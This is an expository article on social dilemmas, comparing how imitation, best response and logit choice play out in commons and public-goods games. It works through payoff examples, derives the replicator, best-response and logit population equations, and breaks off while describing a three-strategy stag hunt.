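# Imitation, best response and logit choice in commons and public-goods games

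## Commons, public goods and three ways of learning

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is better off if no one does. Fishers who share a fishing ground face one every season. A boat that takes more fish earns more, but when every boat takes more, they all earn less. Villagers deciding whether to help pay for a dike face another, because the dike also protects those who pay nothing. Economists and biologists study such situations as games. A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does.

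The traditional way to predict play in a game is to assume that players work out what suits them best and expect the others to do the same. A second approach assumes less reasoning. People start with some behaviour, look around from time to time, and change it by a simple procedure called a revision rule. Three revision rules recur in work on social dilemmas. Under imitation, a person copies someone who earned more. Under best response, they choose whatever pays best against what the others are doing now. Under logit choice, named after the formula for the odds, they lean towards the better-paying actions but sometimes pick a worse one. These rules can lead the same group to very different outcomes, and imitation often leaves a group worse off than selfish calculation would.

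### Paying for a common good

In the public-goods game, n people each decide whether to put one unit of money into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by r and divides the result equally among all n, whether or not they contributed. If k people contribute, a free-rider gains r·k/n and a contributor gains r·k/n − 1.

In a group of four with r = 1.6, each player finishes 0.6 ahead if all four contribute. If one keeps the unit, the other three units grow to 4.8 and everyone receives 1.2, which leaves the free-rider 1.2 ahead and each contributor 0.2 ahead. A player gains the same amount by keeping the unit however many others contribute, because a contributed unit returns r/n = 0.4 to its contributor and 1.6 to the group. The game is therefore a social dilemma whenever r lies between 1 and n. Selfish players contribute nothing and finish with 0, when they could all have had 0.6.

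Two payoff differences in this game are easy to confuse. A free-rider finishes 1 ahead of each contributor in the same group, whatever r is. But switching from contributing to free-riding changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r/n, which can be negative. With r = 5 and four players, each unit contributed returns 1.25 to the contributor, so even a purely selfish player should contribute. If all four do, each finishes with 4. If one then stops, that player drops to 3.75 and the other three drop to 2.75. The player who stopped is now the top earner in the group and looks like the one to copy, despite having lowered their own payoff. Much of the trouble with imitation arises because a choice can leave a player worse off but still ahead of the rest of the group.

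### Sharing a common resource

The best-known social dilemma is about taking from a shared resource rather than contributing to one. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from the extra grazing, which all the herdsmen share. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Lloyd had made the argument in lectures in the 1830s, as Hardin acknowledged, and that two economists had given it a modern form in the 1950s. One of them, Gordon (1954), argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in a fishery is really a sign that the sea yields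 no economic rent. Rent is what fishing brings in above what the same boats and crews could earn elsewhere. Where nobody owns the fish, boats keep arriving until the rent is gone.

Hardin's ruin and Gordon's lost rent are different misfortunes, and it takes some arithmetic to keep them apart. In a commons game each user chooses how much to extract, and more total extraction lowers the return on every unit. Let eight users share a resource. Each takes x units, X is the total that all eight take, and each user earns

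x(144 − X).

The figures come from a laboratory experiment in *Subject-specific Performance Information can worsen the Tragedy of the Commons* (Villena and Zecchetto, 2011), with the payoff scale and a fixed bonus removed. The term 144 − X is the return per unit minus what the same effort would have earned outside the commons.

The eight users' total payoff, X(144 − X), is largest at X = 72, when each uses 9 units and earns 9 × 72 = 648. This is the efficient outcome.

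Self-interested users would depart from it. If one user goes from 9 units to 10, the total rises from 72 to 73 and the net return per unit falls from 72 to 71. That user earns 71 on the extra unit and loses 1 on each of the original 9, for a gain of 62. The other users lose 1 on each of their 63 units, so the group as a whole loses 1. This is a numerical example of Hardin's +1 and −1.

Unlike Hardin's herdsman, who adds animals without limit, a selfish user of this commons stops at some point, because a user's share of the damage grows with their own take. If the other seven take O units between them, a user earns x(144 − O − x), which peaks at x = 72 − O/2. All eight are choosing their best reply when x = 72 − 7x/2, which gives 16 units each. The total is then 128, the net return per unit is 16, and each user earns 256. A seventeenth unit would earn its owner 15 but reduce the return on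 their other 16 units by 1 each, so their payoff would fall to 255. Dropping to 15 units also gives 255. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. Here it gives the group 39.5% of the most it could earn.

Use can rise further, to X = 144, or 18 units each, where the net return and everyone's payoff are zero. This is the open-access outcome Gordon had in mind, in which newcomers keep entering as long as there is anything to gain. With a fixed group of eight it needs another explanation, because it is not a Nash equilibrium. A user who cut back from 18 units to 9 while the others stayed at 18 would earn 81. Villena and Zecchetto mention one possible explanation, that users ignore the effect of their own use on the return. The Nash total also approaches 144 as the number of users grows. With n users it is 144·n/(n + 1), so two users take 96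 units in total and a hundred take almost 143.

| Outcome | Use per person | Total use | Net return per unit | Payoff per person | Share of the possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 9 | 72 | 72 | 648 | 100% |
| Nash equilibrium | 16 | 128 | 16 | 256 | 39.5% |
| Open access | 18 | 144 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The small step from 16 to 18 eliminates the remaining payoff. If x is a firm's output and 144 − X is its profit per item, the same formula describes a Cournot market, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce. The open-access outcome then corresponds to the competitive (or Walrasian) outcome, where the price has fallen to cost. Experiments with imaginary firms therefore count as evidence about the commons, although in a market customers gain when the firms' profits fall.

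"Tragedy of the commons" is a loose label. Villena and Zecchetto apply it to any use above the efficient level, so even 10 units each would qualify. Nash overuse (16 each) and the open-access outcome (18 each) are both tragedies by this definition, but neither damages the resource, because the next round starts from the same 144 however much the eight users take. Physical collapse requires a stock that use can run down. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* models such a stock, which depends on how much people extracted in the previous period. If it regrows fast enough, selfish players preserve it indefinitely and there is no dilemma; if it regrows more slowly, they deplete it. Whether a commons collapses therefore depends partly on how fast the grass or fish regrow, and a fishery that earns nobody any rent can in principle last a long time with fish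 still in it.

### Where a group comes to rest

A Nash equilibrium describes incentives at one point, but it leaves open whether a group would ever get there or stay. Suppose people meet head-on along a narrow path and must each keep left or right. If everyone keeps left, nobody gains by switching, and the same is true if everyone keeps right. An even split is also a Nash equilibrium, since a walker who meets as many left-keepers as right-keepers does equally well either way. But if a few more people happen to keep left, left becomes the better choice, and more walkers switch to it, moving the population further from the even split. A state is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, as it does when a few people stray from the all-left state. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process ends in that state. For the all-left state,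 it consists of every mix in which more than half keep left.

Stability depends on how people revise their choices as well as on the game. Suppose that all eight users of the commons simultaneously choose their best reply to the previous round, with a limit of 30 units each, as in Villena and Zecchetto's experiment. If they start at 17 units, one above the Nash level, each sees the others take 119 units and cuts back to 12.5. The others' total is then 87.5, so each user raises their take to 28.25. The others' total rises to nearly 198, and the best reply is to take nothing. After that, the group alternates between 30 and 0 for ever. But Villena and Zecchetto cite a proof that if each user has some chance of keeping their old choice in any round, the group reaches 16 units each and stays there.

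### What each rule asks of a person

Imitation requires the least knowledge. Someone who imitates successful people has to see what some others did and earned, but need not know the formula or even that the return falls with use. However, imitators can only copy what somebody is already doing. If all eight users take 9 units, copying changes nothing, although any one of them would gain by taking more. If one of them then takes 10 by mistake, that user earns 710 while the others earn 639, and the others can copy the larger take.

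A player using best response needs to know the payoff formula and the total the others took, and must be able to calculate the most profitable amount to take, which is 16 units if the others took 112 and 22 if they took 100. The player doesn't need to know what anyone else earned. Villena and Zecchetto rank best response among the most sophisticated forms of learning because of these requirements, and most people outside a laboratory would struggle to apply it exactly.

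Logit choice requires much the same knowledge as best response but allows for mistakes. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very large values it approaches best response. If the others take 112 units, taking 16 earns 256, taking 15 or 17 earns 255, and taking 30 earns 60. A best responder always takes 16, while a logit chooser with a moderate β takes 15, 16 and 17 about equally often and hardly ever takes 30. Every action has some chance of being chosen, so a strategy that nobody uses can reappear, which cannot happen under pure imitation.

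### Several rules under one name

"Imitation" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. Someone who imitates the average takes whatever the others took on average last round. Villena and Zecchetto show that a group of such people settles at its initial average. Under "imitate the best", each user copies the action that earned most among those observed in the last round. If all eight users do this and make rare mistakes, the long-run result is the open-access outcome. A third rule is to copy the exemplary person, whose action would give the largest total payoff if everybody adopted it. In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) compare rules of this kind in markets with three firms. In theory, copying the successful firm leads to the competitive outcome, copying the exemplary firm leads to the collusive outcome, which maximizes the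 firms' joint profit, and best responding to beliefs about what the others will do leads to the Nash outcome.

The outcome of imitation also depends on whose behaviour people can see. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, call the people whose actions and payoffs an imitator observes the reference group. In their three-player market, copying the top earner among one's own competitors leads to the competitive outcome, while copying the top earner among people who hold the same position in other groups leads to the Nash outcome. Competitors in one market all face the same price, so the firm that produces most earns most, even when producing less would have earned it more. Comparison with a counterpart in another market is a better guide to how profitable an action is. Apesteguia and colleagues concluded that whom people copy matters more than how they copy. One rule in their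 analysis is an exception. It sometimes copies actions that did worse, and players who follow it can end up at any common output, whoever they observe. The published version (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler 2007) more cautiously attributes the differences mainly to information and to a lesser extent to the rules.

The effect of copying on a commons depends on who copies whom and on other conditions. Copying based on comparison with direct rivals can push use above the Nash level even if the resource never changes. In a large population without direct rivals, copying can go wrong because a useful strategy has died out and nobody is left to copy it from. A resource that shrinks with use can collapse under any of the three revision rules if it regrows slowly enough. Someone who sees only an overgrazed field cannot tell which of these happened.

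## From individual rules to population equations

A revision rule describes how one person chooses. To find out where a whole village or fishing fleet ends up, we have to add up the choices of many people, which is easiest in a large population with only two options. Let x be the share of people who cooperate, for instance by contributing to a public good. Everyone else defects, which in that game means free-riding. Each person reconsiders from time to time. A defector who switches raises x, and a cooperator who switches lowers it. If x' stands for the speed at which x changes, then

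x' = (1 − x) × (rate at which a defector switches) − x × (rate at which a cooperator switches).

The first term is the inflow from defectors and the second is the outflow of cooperators. The rates in this equation depend on whether individuals follow imitation, best response or logit choice.

In *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sandholm (2015) derives the population equation from individual behavior by imagining that each person has an alarm clock that rings at random times, and considers switching strategies when it rings. In a population of N people, one switch moves x by only 1/N, so many people revise before conditions change much, and the randomness in their choices averages out. The larger the population, the more closely it follows the equation over any fixed period. Over unlimited time, however, rare runs of chance events can eventually carry a finite population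 far from the predicted path.

Switching depends on g, the payoff of cooperating minus the payoff of defecting. In the public-goods game with r = 1.6 and groups of four formed at random from a large population, a player's three partners include 3x contributors on average. A free-rider therefore earns 0.4 × 3x = 1.2x on average, and a contributor earns 1.2x + 0.4 − 1 = 1.2x − 0.6, so g = −0.6 whatever the others do. With r = 5, g = +0.25. In a commons game, g usually changes with x.

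### Copying someone who earns more

Suppose that a person who reconsiders meets someone at random, compares payoffs, and copies the other with a probability proportional to the other's lead. A defector meets a cooperator with probability x. If cooperators earn more, the defector then switches with probability c·g, where c is a constant small enough to keep the probability below 1. The inflow is (1 − x) × x × c·g, and no cooperator has a reason to leave. If defectors earn more, the inflow is zero and the outflow is x × (1 − x) × c·(−g). Both cases give the same formula, and since c affects only the speed, it is usual to leave it out:

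x' = x(1 − x)g.

This is the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978 as a model of biological evolution, in which successful strategies spread because their users have more offspring. Cooperators' payoff advantage over the population average is (1 − x)g, so the cooperating share x grows at a rate proportional to x times this advantage. The same holds for each strategy when there are more than two.

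The derivation has so far treated all cooperators as earning the same amount, but their payoffs depend on their partners. When half the population contributes and r = 1.6, a contributor with generous partners out-earns a free-rider with stingy ones in 7 out of 64 meetings, so some free-riders start contributing even though contributors earn less on average. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that the derivation still holds if the switching probability is proportional to the payoff lead. Averaged over all meetings, with a deficit counted as zero, the free-rider's lead is 0.628 and the contributor's is 0.028. The net flow toward free-riding is therefore proportional to the difference, 0.6, which is exactly the gap between the average payoffs.

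*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996) gives a reason to copy others with a probability proportional to their payoff lead, rather than to copy anyone who did better. Schlag studied people who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs, remember nothing from earlier rounds, and see what one other person did and earned. A rule that never lowers a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds behind each action, can only involve copying, because an action that nobody in view has tried might be the worst one. It must also respond linearly to payoff differences, since luck then averages out.

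Copying anyone who did better fails this test. Suppose that a safe action always yields 1, while a risky one yields 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, or 4 on average. A safe player who meets a risky player sees a higher payoff and switches 40% of the time, while a risky player who meets a safe player has earned nothing and switches 60% of the time. In a large population, the safe action therefore spreads until everyone uses it, although it yields a quarter as much on average. If people instead copy someone who did better with a probability equal to one tenth of the payoff difference, the safe player switches with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the risky player with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the risky action spreads.

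Among the rules that pass the test, Schlag found a group that raises expected payoffs fastest in every situation. Proportional imitation at the highest feasible rate is the only one in this group that never copies someone who did worse, and it involves the least switching. In a follow-up, Björnerstedt and Schlag let learning rules compete and found that evolution favours a class of imitative rules with this improving property.

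Another of the fastest-improving rules needs even less information. People look only at their own payoff, become more likely to switch the lower it is, and then copy whomever they meet. If K is a payoff high enough to satisfy anyone, a defector switches at rate (K − defector's payoff) × x and a cooperator at rate (K − cooperator's payoff) × (1 − x). Subtracting the flow out of cooperation from the flow into it cancels K and leaves x(1 − x)g. Schlag notes that Björnerstedt and Weibull had used a variant of this rule in 1993. According to Ania's *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, Björnerstedt and Weibull's *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (1996) also derives the replicator equation for a very large population whose members mimic better performers they observe at random. Sandholm credits Björnerstedt and Weibull as among the first to derive such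 equations from individual revision rules.

Schlag extended his guarantee to games, where people's choices affect one another, but there it is weaker because the rule improves a person's payoff only given what the others are doing now. With r = 1.6, a contributor who switches to free-riding gains 0.6 on average, so every such switch is an improvement in Schlag's sense. But each switch also lowers the population's average payoff, which is 0.6x.

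### Choosing the best reply

Under best response, if cooperating pays more, every defector who reconsiders switches and no cooperator does. With one revision per person per period on average, the inflow is 1 − x and the outflow is zero, so x' = 1 − x. If defecting pays more, x' = −x. Let BR(x) be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and both fit into one line:

x' = BR(x) − x.

Only the sign of g now matters, not its size, which makes a large difference to speed. Suppose that 99% of the population contributes and r = 1.6. A free-rider in one group can earn at most 1.8 more than a contributor in another, so proportional imitators can switch with a probability of at most their payoff deficit divided by 1.8. At that maximum rate, they need about 14 periods to bring the contributing share down to half, while best responders need 0.7 of a period. If the payoff gap shrank to a tenth and the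 imitators still divided by 1.8, they would take ten times as long, but best responders would be just as fast.

Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, point out that imitators and best responders always move in the same direction when there are two actions, differing only in speed, but can reach different outcomes when there are three.

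When the two options have equal payoffs, the equation has more than one solution. If walkers on the narrow path are evenly split between left and right, they can stay split, start drifting towards one side at once, or start drifting after a delay.

### Choosing with errors

For a logit chooser, the odds of cooperating over defecting are e^(βg) to 1, so the probability of cooperating is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−βg)).

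This probability does not depend on what the person was doing before. Defectors therefore switch at rate p and cooperators at rate 1 − p, and the rate equation becomes (1 − x)p − x(1 − p), which simplifies to

x' = 1/(1 + e^(−βg)) − x.

At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the payoffs, and the population drifts towards an even split. As β grows, p approaches 1 if g is positive and 0 if g is negative, and the equation approaches the best-response equation. With g = −0.6, a person who reconsiders contributes with probability 35% at β = 1, 4.7% at β = 5 and about 0.0006% at β = 20. In the limit, the two rules differ only at g = 0, where a logit chooser picks each option half the time however large β is.

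Sandholm shows that the logit formula also results if everybody optimises exactly but each person's payoffs include a random component that an observer can't see. The "errors" may then be differences between people.

Since g is constant in the public-goods example, x settles at p. At β = 5 and r = 1.6, 4.7% of the population contributes, even though contributing always lowers the contributor's own payoff. Experimental economists call such a resting point a quantal response equilibrium.

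### Why copying cannot revive a lost strategy

Unlike the other two equations, the replicator equation contains the factor x(1 − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 because imitators can copy only what somebody is already doing. Under imitation, every uniform population is therefore a rest point, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium.

With r = 5, contributing raises even a selfish player's own payoff. The table shows how fast the share of contributors changes in this case, in percentage points per period. The figures assume that each person revises once per period and that imitators copy at the highest rate the payoffs allow.

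| Share contributing now | Proportional imitation | Best response | Logit, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +100 | +77.7 |
| 1% | +0.06 | +99 | +76.7 |
| 50% | +1.6 | +50 | +27.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −22.3 |

Sandholm notes that a resting point like the one at 0% is not a natural prediction, because it is unstable and a population with both strategies present never approaches it. But a population that starts near it can take a long time to move away. If one person in a thousand contributes at the start, the equation gives about 110 periods for the share of contributors to reach half.

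The equation also never reduces a strategy's share to exactly zero in finite time. In a real group a strategy can disappear, since a share of 0.06% in a village of a thousand is less than one person. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, which models finite populations that learn by imitation, explains that without occasional experimentation everyone ends up doing the same thing, and imitation alone cannot bring back the lost strategies. Modellers therefore usually add a small probability that people try something at random.

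Whether a lost strategy can return depends on whether people take their ideas from other people or from knowledge of the options. People who compare payoffs in pairs can bring it back if they pick the alternative from a list of possible strategies, which includes those nobody uses. For positive g, the switching rate is then proportional to g alone, and x' = (1 − x)g, which is above zero even at x = 0. Sandholm lists this as the Smith dynamic. People who aim for the best reply cannot bring it back if they adopt it only when they meet someone who already uses it. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that they follow the best-response equation multiplied by the share of people who use the best reply.

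### What people need to know

The imitators described above need at most two payoffs, their own and one other person's, while best responders and logit choosers need the payoff of every option. Those payoffs are a little easier to learn in a large population than they were for the eight users of the commons. With thousands of users, one person's switch hardly changes the return, so what others earn from an action today is a good guide to what a newcomer would earn. People still need the payoff formula or some other source for an option that nobody uses. Best response also demands precision, because a tiny mistake about which option pays more reverses the choice. Sandholm considers such precision too much to expect of people who follow simple rules. A logit chooser's probabilities shift only slightly after a small mistake.

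People need not stick to one rule. In experiments on Cournot markets, best response and imitation frequently coexist, and the information players receive affects how common each is, according to the review of earlier work in *Evolving Rules* (2025). It also cites evidence by Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel that the same person uses both. The rate equation can handle this. If a person uses best response for a fraction m of revisions and proportional imitation for the rest, then

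x' = m(BR(x) − x) + (1 − m)·c·x(1 − x)g.

When x = 0 and g is positive, this equals m, so a population whose members calculate even 1% of the time cannot remain stuck on the strategy with the lower payoff.

### Copying rules that give a different equation

Many models of social dilemmas use the Fermi rule, named after a formula from physics. A person meets someone at random and copies them with probability

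1/(1 + e^(−s × lead)),

where the lead is the other person's payoff minus one's own and s sets how strongly payoffs matter. The formula looks like logit choice, but it compares two people and logit compares two options. A Fermi imitator also sometimes copies a person who earned less.

If all cooperators earn the same and all defectors earn the same, let q be the probability that a defector who meets a cooperator switches. A cooperator who meets a defector then switches with probability 1 − q. The inflow is (1 − x)x·q, the outflow is x(1 − x)(1 − q), and the difference is

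x' = x(1 − x)·tanh(sg/2).

The tanh function is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. So when s is small, the right-hand side of the equation is approximately x(1 − x)·sg/2, which gives the replicator equation at a slower speed. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) describes the full equation as a nonlinear replicator equation, and *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that the Fermi rule does not reproduce the standard replicator equation.

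At s = 1, the Fermi rule gives an equation that still contains a hyperbolic tangent, so it is not the replicator equation. As s goes to infinity, the equation becomes x' = x(1 − x) when cooperating pays more, which differs from best response because it keeps the factor x. If 1% of the population cooperates, best responders increase that share a hundred times as fast as Fermi imitators do, and if nobody cooperates, the imitators never start cooperating. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) repeats a common shorthand that wrongly equates the Fermi rule with the replicator equation at s = 1 and with best response as s goes to infinity.

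With two strategies, if everyone using the same strategy gets the same payoff, the mistake affects only how fast the population moves, because tanh(sg/2) always has the same sign as g. The mistake becomes serious when people compare payoffs that depend on luck. At very large s, a Fermi imitator copies anyone who did better, so in Schlag's example with the safe and risky actions, the population moves towards the action with the lower average payoff.

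The Fermi rule is one of many departures. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert show in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* that different individual-level processes lead to different versions of the replicator equation. Some departures affect which strategies survive, as well as how fast the population changes. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) reports Mertikopoulos and Viossat's finding that if imitators favour rare strategies, a strategy whose payoff is always lower than another's can survive at substantial levels. Rules that favour common strategies can let an inferior strategy take over if it starts with a majority. Writing down a population equation therefore requires knowing which imitation rule people use.

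### The replicator equation without copying

The replicator equation does not imply that players copy one another, either. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied players who learn only from their own rewards. In the simplest version, called Cross learning, a player cooperates with probability p and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which makes the player more likely to repeat the action just taken. After cooperating, p rises by α × reward × (1 − p), and after defecting, it falls by α × reward × p, where α sets the step size.

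Suppose that p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and that cooperating brings 0.4 and defecting 0.8. Cooperating raises p to 0.52, and defecting lowers it to 0.46. Each happens half the time, so p falls by 0.01 on average. In general the average change is

p × α × (reward for cooperating) × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × α × (reward for defecting) × p,

or α·p(1 − p) times the difference in rewards. As α approaches zero, the random steps average out and p follows the replicator equation. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, state this limit for two-player games. Börgers and Sarin attach conditions to their result. Where these fail, the replicator equation still plays an important part, but an additional effect, which they call probability matching, comes in.

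Here p(1 − p) arises for a different reason. Players who never cooperate receive no rewards that would reinforce cooperation, so they lose the strategy through habit, even if their neighbours' behaviour does not change.

In the imitation model x is a share of people, while here p is one person's probability of cooperating, so the two can behave differently. If half the people in a population always cooperate and half never do, the average is 0.5. Imitators would then switch at their fastest, but Cross learners would not change at all, because each of them has p = 0 or p = 1. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) finds countless such resting states in a large population of Cross learners. Adding exploration, so that players sometimes try an option they expect to be worse, can change which states are stable, as Leonardos and Piliouras showed for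 a related learning rule discussed in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026).

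## Large populations with fixed payoffs: what each rule makes stable

When a population is large and payoffs depend only on what people are doing now, the three population equations are enough to work out where behaviour settles. Imitators compare themselves with people from the whole population, so they rarely copy a direct rival, and use does not deplete any resource. This setting isolates the effect of the revision rule, which is small in the simplest social dilemma.

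### When free-riding always pays more

Suppose people play the public-goods game in random groups of five, with r = 3. A contributed unit returns 3/5 = 0.6 to the person who gave it, so contributing changes that person's payoff by g = −0.4 whatever the others do. Each person gains 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does.

The replicator equation becomes x' = −0.4x(1 − x) and the best-response equation becomes x' = −x. Both right-hand sides are negative whenever the population contains both contributors and free-riders, so contributions die out from any mixed starting point. Under the replicator equation, a population in which everyone contributes stays that way because imitators have no free-rider to copy.

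Under the replicator equation, the ratio of contributors to free-riders shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.4t). When contributors fall from 90% of the population to 10%, this ratio falls from 9 to 1/9, which takes ln(81)/0.4, or about 11 time units. Under best response, the contributing share itself shrinks in proportion to e^(−t), so the same fall takes ln(9), or about 2.2 time units.

These time units are conventions. For best response, one unit is the time in which the average person revises once. For imitators who copy at the highest rate the payoffs allow, the 11 units correspond to about 31 revisions per person. The choice of units doesn't affect the shape of the decline. Under best response, contributing declines fastest at the start, when the most contributors are left to switch. Under imitation, it declines slowly at first, because free-riders are still rare, and fastest when the population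 is evenly split between contributors and free-riders.

Logit choosers settle somewhere else. Their equation has a single resting point,

x = 1/(1 + e^(0.4β)),

which gives about 40% contributors at β = 1 and 12% at β = 5. They are better off for their mistakes. A mistaken contribution costs the person who makes it 0.4 but brings the other four members of the group 2.4 between them. The average payoff in this game is 2x, so the population earns 0.80 per person at β = 1 and 0.24 at β = 5, while perfectly accurate selfish players earn nothing.

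### Contributions that come from error

In most experiments people can give any part of their money, and small mistakes then cost less than large ones. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, worked out what logit choice implies in that case. They looked for a logit equilibrium, a spread of contributions that reproduces itself when everyone expects it and responds with logit choice. In general this is a circular problem, but here the others' contributions add the same amount to the payoff of every option, so they drop out of the formula. If m = r/n is the return on a unit to the person who gives it, the likelihood of contributing y is proportional to

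e^(−β(1 − m)y),

for y between zero and the whole endowment. When m is below 1, the most likely contribution is nothing, and larger ones become steadily rarer.

With an endowment of 1, m = 0.6 and β = 5, people contribute 34% of the endowment on average, compared with 12% at the same β when they must contribute all or nothing. The average is higher when they can give part of the endowment because giving a tenth of it lowers their payoff by only 0.04.

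Error alone also explains why contributions rise with m, which Nash equilibrium does not. Selfish players who make no mistakes give nothing at any m below 1. Logit choosers give more as m rises because they lose less by contributing, and raising m from 0.6 to 0.75 lifts the average contribution from 34% to 40%.

Group size needs more care, because a group can grow in two ways. If r stays at 3 while the group doubles to ten, m falls to 0.3 and the average contribution drops to 25%. If r doubles as well, m stays at 0.6, and the model then gives the same individual contributions in both groups. Yet in experiments with m fixed at 0.3, contributions rose from 6% of the endowment in groups of four to 58% in groups of forty. Anderson and colleagues therefore added altruism. If a person values a dollar in someone else's pocket at a dollars in their own, the net cost of a contributed unit falls from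 1 − m to

1 − m − a·m·(n − 1),

and the last term grows with the number of people who benefit. Their estimate of a was 0.067. At m = 0.3, that small amount of concern makes full contribution the best choice, errors aside, once a group has 36 members. The explanation is incomplete, since at m = 0.75 group size made no difference in the same experiments.

Altruism without error cannot fully explain contributions either. When m is above 1, even a purely selfish player should give everything, and altruism strengthens that incentive, but people still keep some of their money. Errors explain this shortfall because they pull the average towards half the endowment, whether the error-free contribution is above or below it. When the public good loses value as more of it accumulates, selfish players contribute a moderate amount, and Anderson and colleagues show that errors put the average between this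 Nash level and half the endowment. In that game a larger group contributes more in total, although each member gives less.

Their account also fits the usual pattern in experiments, where people give about half at first and less in later rounds. If each person shifts towards what pays better, subject to random shocks, the population converges to the logit equilibrium from any starting point. Miller and Andreoni had explained the decline in 1991 with the replicator equation, under which free-riders spread because they earn more than the average. Under that equation contributions fall to zero, whereas under the logit process they settle above it. Anderson and colleagues note that full free-riding is unusual even after 60 rounds, which favours a process with errors but does not show that those errors follow the logit formula.

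### Dilemmas with more than one outcome

In other dilemmas the better choice depends on how many people cooperate. *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) sorts all two-option games between randomly matched pairs by the sign of g when nobody cooperates and when everybody does. If g is negative in both cases, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person version of the public-goods game. If the sign differs between the two cases, the game is either a snowdrift game or a stag hunt.

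In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Getting home is worth 4 to each, and clearing the road costs 2, which they split if both shovel. A driver whose partner shovels earns 3 by helping and 4 by waiting in the car. A driver whose partner waits earns 2 by shovelling alone and 0 by waiting. If a share x of drivers shovel, the average gain from shovelling rather than waiting is g = 2 − 3x. Shovelling therefore earns more than waiting when fewer than two thirds of drivers shovel, and less when more do, so the population settles at two thirds shovelling. Drivers then earn 2.67 on average, less than the 3 they would earn if all of them shovelled.

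In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes after a hare always gets 0.4, while one who goes after a stag gets 1 if the partner does the same and nothing otherwise. Here g = x − 0.4, so hunting stag is better only if more than 40% of the others do it. The population ends up all hunting stag if it starts above 40% and all hunting hare if it starts below.

Public goods that need a minimum number of contributors combine both patterns. Suppose that a dike is worth 4 to each of five villagers, and that at least three of them must pay 1 for it to be built. A villager's payment matters only if exactly two of the other four pay. With a share x of payers in the population this happens with probability 6x²(1 − x)², so

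g = 24x²(1 − x)² − 1.

The expected gain from paying is positive when between 29% and 71% of villagers pay. Below 29%, people stop paying because too few others pay for their own payment to make a difference. Above 29%, the share who pay moves to 71%, where the dike gets built 86% of the time and the remaining villagers rely on the others to pay for it.

Replicator and best-response dynamics move a mixed population in the same direction in all these games, because that direction depends only on the sign of g. This holds for curved payoffs like those of the dike as well as for the pairwise games that Golman and Page consider. If both strategies are present at the start, a large group of imitators is therefore no more likely to end in the bad outcome than a large group of best responders.

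Logit choosers can settle at different states. The table gives the share of cooperators at which each population settles. If a population has two such states, the last figure is the share that separates their basins of attraction.

| Game | g(x) | Replicator and best response | Logit, β = 2 | Logit, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, n = 5, r = 3 | −0.4 | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Snowdrift | 2 − 3x | 67% | 60% | 65% |
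| Stag hunt | x − 0.4 | 0% or 100%, divided at 40% | 60% | 2% or 100%, divided at 33% |
| Dike, three of five must pay | 24x²(1 − x)² − 1 | 0% or 71%, divided at 29% | 64% | 0% or 69%, divided at 26% |

In the stag hunt, errors can change the number of resting points as well as their position. A resting point must satisfy x = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − 0.4))). At β = 2 the right-hand side responds so weakly to x that the only solution is near 0.60. At β = 10 there are three, near 0.02, 0.33 and 1.00, and the middle one is unstable. Gavin and colleagues prove that, among games with a straight-line g, only coordination games such as the stag hunt go from one resting point to three as β grows. The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game have a single one at every β. As β grows, the logit resting points approach the Nash equilibria, including the unstable one.

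For this stag hunt the switch happens at β ≈ 6.9. Suppose everybody starts by hunting hare. At β = 6.5, enough hunters try for a stag by mistake to make it slightly more attractive, which draws in more. The share hunting stag rises slowly past 40% after about 15 revisions per person, then climbs quickly to 98%, where the average payoff is 0.96. At β = 10 the hunters make fewer mistakes, so the share stays near 2% and the average payoff is 0.39. More accurate choices make this population worse off because they keep it in a bad equilibrium.

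### When a third option separates the rules

With three or more options, a second-best strategy can grow under imitation but never under best response. Golman and Page built games in which this small difference changes the outcome from almost every starting point. One is a stag hunt with two added strategies, predator and prey. Playing safe gives a payoff of 2. Cooperating gives 1 plus 10 times the share of cooperators, so it beats playing safe if more than 10% cooperate. Predators gain 100 times the share of prey, and prey lose 100 times the share of predators. Prey always do worse than people who play safe, but some people may start out as prey.

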